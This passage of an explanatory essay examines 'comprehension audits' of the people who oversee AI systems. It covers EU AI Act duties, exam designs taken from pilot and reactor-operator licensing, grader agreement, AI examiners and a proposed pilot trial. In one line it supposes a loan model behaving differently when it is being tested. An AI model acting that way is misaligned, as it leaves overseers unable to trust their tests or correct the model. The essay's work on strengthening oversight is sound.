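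Lin and colleagues' advice for cases where nobody can reach the threshold is more useful. They say the organisation should redesign the system so that people can follow it, reduce what it asks of the overseer, or move the responsibility to someone who can carry it. Bodkin and colleagues, by contrast, would excuse the people and let the work continue when a comprehension audit finds that nobody can explain a model's behaviour.

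### What the law requires

European law mentions an overseer's understanding but does not require anyone to test it. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, suppliers must provide high-risk AI systems in a way that enables overseers to understand a system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output, stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. Suppliers only have to make understanding possible, so they could arguably comply by providing an excellent manual, even if no overseer reads it. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it doesn't prescribe an examination either. However, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) counts overseers' proper understanding among the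 requirements for effective oversight, so a regulator could reasonably ask a bank for evidence of it.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the deadline for some systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists credit scoring among them. AI built into certain regulated products has until 2 August 2028. The regulation also limits the duties for older systems. If a private bank puts its loan model into service before December 2027, the duties will apply only if the bank significantly changes the model's design after that date.

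### How other professions examine people

Bodkin and colleagues liken their meeting to a thesis defence and their reports to those used in licensing nuclear operators and certifying pilots. In the United States, reactor operators take a written examination and an operating test, part of it in a simulated control room, where the examiner can stage a fault that the operator has never seen. Trainee pilots answer an examiner's questions and then fly with the examiner on board. In both professions, the examiner sees what people do as well as what they say. A bank can test its overseers in a similar way cheaply by using a copy of the loan model as a simulator, as long as the model doesn't behave differently when someone is testing it.

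Operators and pilots also have to requalify at intervals. There is good reason for overseers to do the same, since someone who passed two years ago may no longer be able to. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI agents erodes the skills oversight needs, because people no longer do the work that taught them those skills. The World Economic Forum's opinion article *The oversight paradox* recommends regular practice without the AI, just as pilots have to fly without autopilot.

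A thesis defence is closest to the audit in form, since the examiners have read the work and question its author about it. But a doctoral candidate has plenty of time to prepare, and it doesn't matter if she came to understand a chapter only the week before.

Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that nuclear and similar regimes certify people's understanding of engineered systems whose principles are well known, whereas AI overseers have to understand systems whose principles are not. An examiner who asks a reactor operator about a loss of coolant already knows the right answer, but one who asks an overseer about a trained model may have to run an experiment to find it.

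### Would two examiners agree?

Oral answers are hard to mark consistently. Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion (2026), in *Explain Your Code*, describe a course at New York University's Stern business school in which one AI gave students an oral exam and a panel of AI models graded them. The models agreed poorly at first. After consulting one another, they came within a point of each other on about 60% of ratings and matched exactly on 29%. The consultation may have corrected some mistakes, or some models may have just adopted the others' ratings.

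Human auditors might disagree about another of Bodkin and colleagues' invented cases. An engineer sees a test result swing by six points, reruns the test, gets a normal result and reports only that one. Under questioning, the engineer lists three possible causes, doesn't know which is right and cannot justify leaving out the first result. Bodkin and colleagues pass the engineer because they see an error of scientific judgement that the engineer can reason about. Another auditor could fairly reply that someone who cannot justify leaving out a result does not understand the analysis.

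In the proposed trial, two auditors would grade separately and should agree on at least 90% of their ratings. This threshold is less strict than it sounds, because two auditors who each gave a pass at random 95% of the time would agree on 90.5% of ratings by chance. The trial would need a measure that corrects for chance agreement, and enough weak teams to show whether both auditors fail the same ones.

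### Objections and replies

Audits take a lot of expert time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that 22 audits would take two auditors about three months, or 1,000 hours in total, which is about 45 hours for each 90-minute meeting. The company's own staff would spend only about 150 hours. The auditors would spend much of their time learning about the work, because otherwise they could not ask questions that the contributors hadn't rehearsed. A bank's examinations would take less time after the first, since its overseers all watch the same model. Halting a release would be a greater burden than the audit hours. A company racing its competitors would be tempted to weaken the standard, so Bodkin and colleagues would eventually like the law to impose it on everyone.

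Anxious people and those working in a second language may understand more than they can say under questioning. The auditors are supposed to allow for this, give people time and check their own understanding of each answer. But they also consider how much effort an answer took, and a nervous engineer who understands the system may struggle as visibly as one who doesn't. Written answers would help, but they would also make it easier to get secret help from an AI unless someone supervised the room.

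Auditors can have reasons to overlook a gap. A company's own auditors may come under pressure just before a release, while outside auditors may depend on the company for fees or access. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) compares in-house, outsourced and mixed arrangements. Bodkin and colleagues consider a compulsory outside audit a strong safeguard if the company doesn't choose the auditor. For the same reason, a bank should not let the firm that sold it the loan model supply the examiner.

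The examination may also lead the organisation to blame an individual. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to prevent it. Bodkin and colleagues respond by making the contributors responsible as a group, protecting individuals from punishment and directing the consequences at the organisation. At the bank, this would mean asking why the overseer failed. If she predicted approval for application 4127 because the explanation implies it, the bank needs to improve the explanation, and disciplining her would only teach the next overseer to hide any doubts.

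### Could an AI be the examiner?

An AI examiner would remove most of the cost. At Bar-Ilan University in Israel, Sarne and colleagues used one to examine 247 students on programs they had submitted for an operating systems course. It asked each student three questions about particular lines of their program, adjusting the difficulty according to the student's answers. Staff had removed topics that students could have handled just by reading the assignment. The students typed their answers in Hebrew or English in a recorded room, and had 16 minutes, or 19 if they were entitled to extra time. The average AI cost was at most $1.37 per examination. In another course that Sarne and colleagues mention, 21 staff needed about 180 hours to give 628 students two five-minute oral examinations each.

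Automated tests of the students' programs hardly distinguished one student from another, because the scores were close to the maximum. The examination scores had almost no correlation with the quality of the code (−0.07) but a moderate one with the students' average grades across their degree (0.42). This could mean that the AI was measuring understanding, or that it was rewarding students who are generally able or write well. Sarne and colleagues did not compare the AI's grades with those of human examiners.

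In their system, a second AI graded the transcript without direct access to the program, so it had to rely on the first AI's quotations and its score for each answer. If the first AI misread the code, the second would have had trouble noticing. To avoid this weakness when examining overseers, the bank would need to give both AIs direct access to the decision log.

Bodkin and colleagues let auditors use AI to prepare but require people to conduct the meeting and take responsibility for the grade. A bank could similarly have an AI give overseers short monthly tests with questions from the decision log, and have a person conduct the examination that decides whether an overseer keeps the role.

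### A trial that could fail

Nobody has yet piloted a comprehension audit. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither has promised to let them test what its staff understand. Bodkin and colleagues suggest starting with 22 audits at one company, where the auditors would have no power to halt a release. Outright failures might be too rare to measure, so the auditors would also record minor gaps in understanding.

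They acknowledge that if the auditors found no gaps, the trial could not show whether the staff understood their work or the audits failed to detect ignorance. One remedy would be to include some people known not to understand the work. The company could give a few engineers from other teams two days with the documents and an AI's summary, then send them to the meeting as if they had done the work. If the auditors passed them as often as the real contributors, a pass would be weak evidence of understanding. A bank could test its own examination in the same way by sending in someone who has read only the explanation.
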